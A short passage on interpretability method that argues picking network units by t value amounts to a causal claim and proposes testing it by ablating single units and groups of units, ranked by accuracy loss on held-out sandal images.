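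A paper that selects units by *t* value and then calls them "the units for mathematics" makes a causal claim, and Jamaa and colleagues were right to test it as one. If the aim is to find the units that a network needs to recognize sandals, the most direct method is to switch off each unit in turn, rank the units by the loss of accuracy on half of the sandal images, and confirm the ranking on the other half. For a layer of 784 units, this takes 784 runs through the images, which is practical in a small network. This method will still miss units whose role other units can take over, so it is worth switching off groups of similar units as well.
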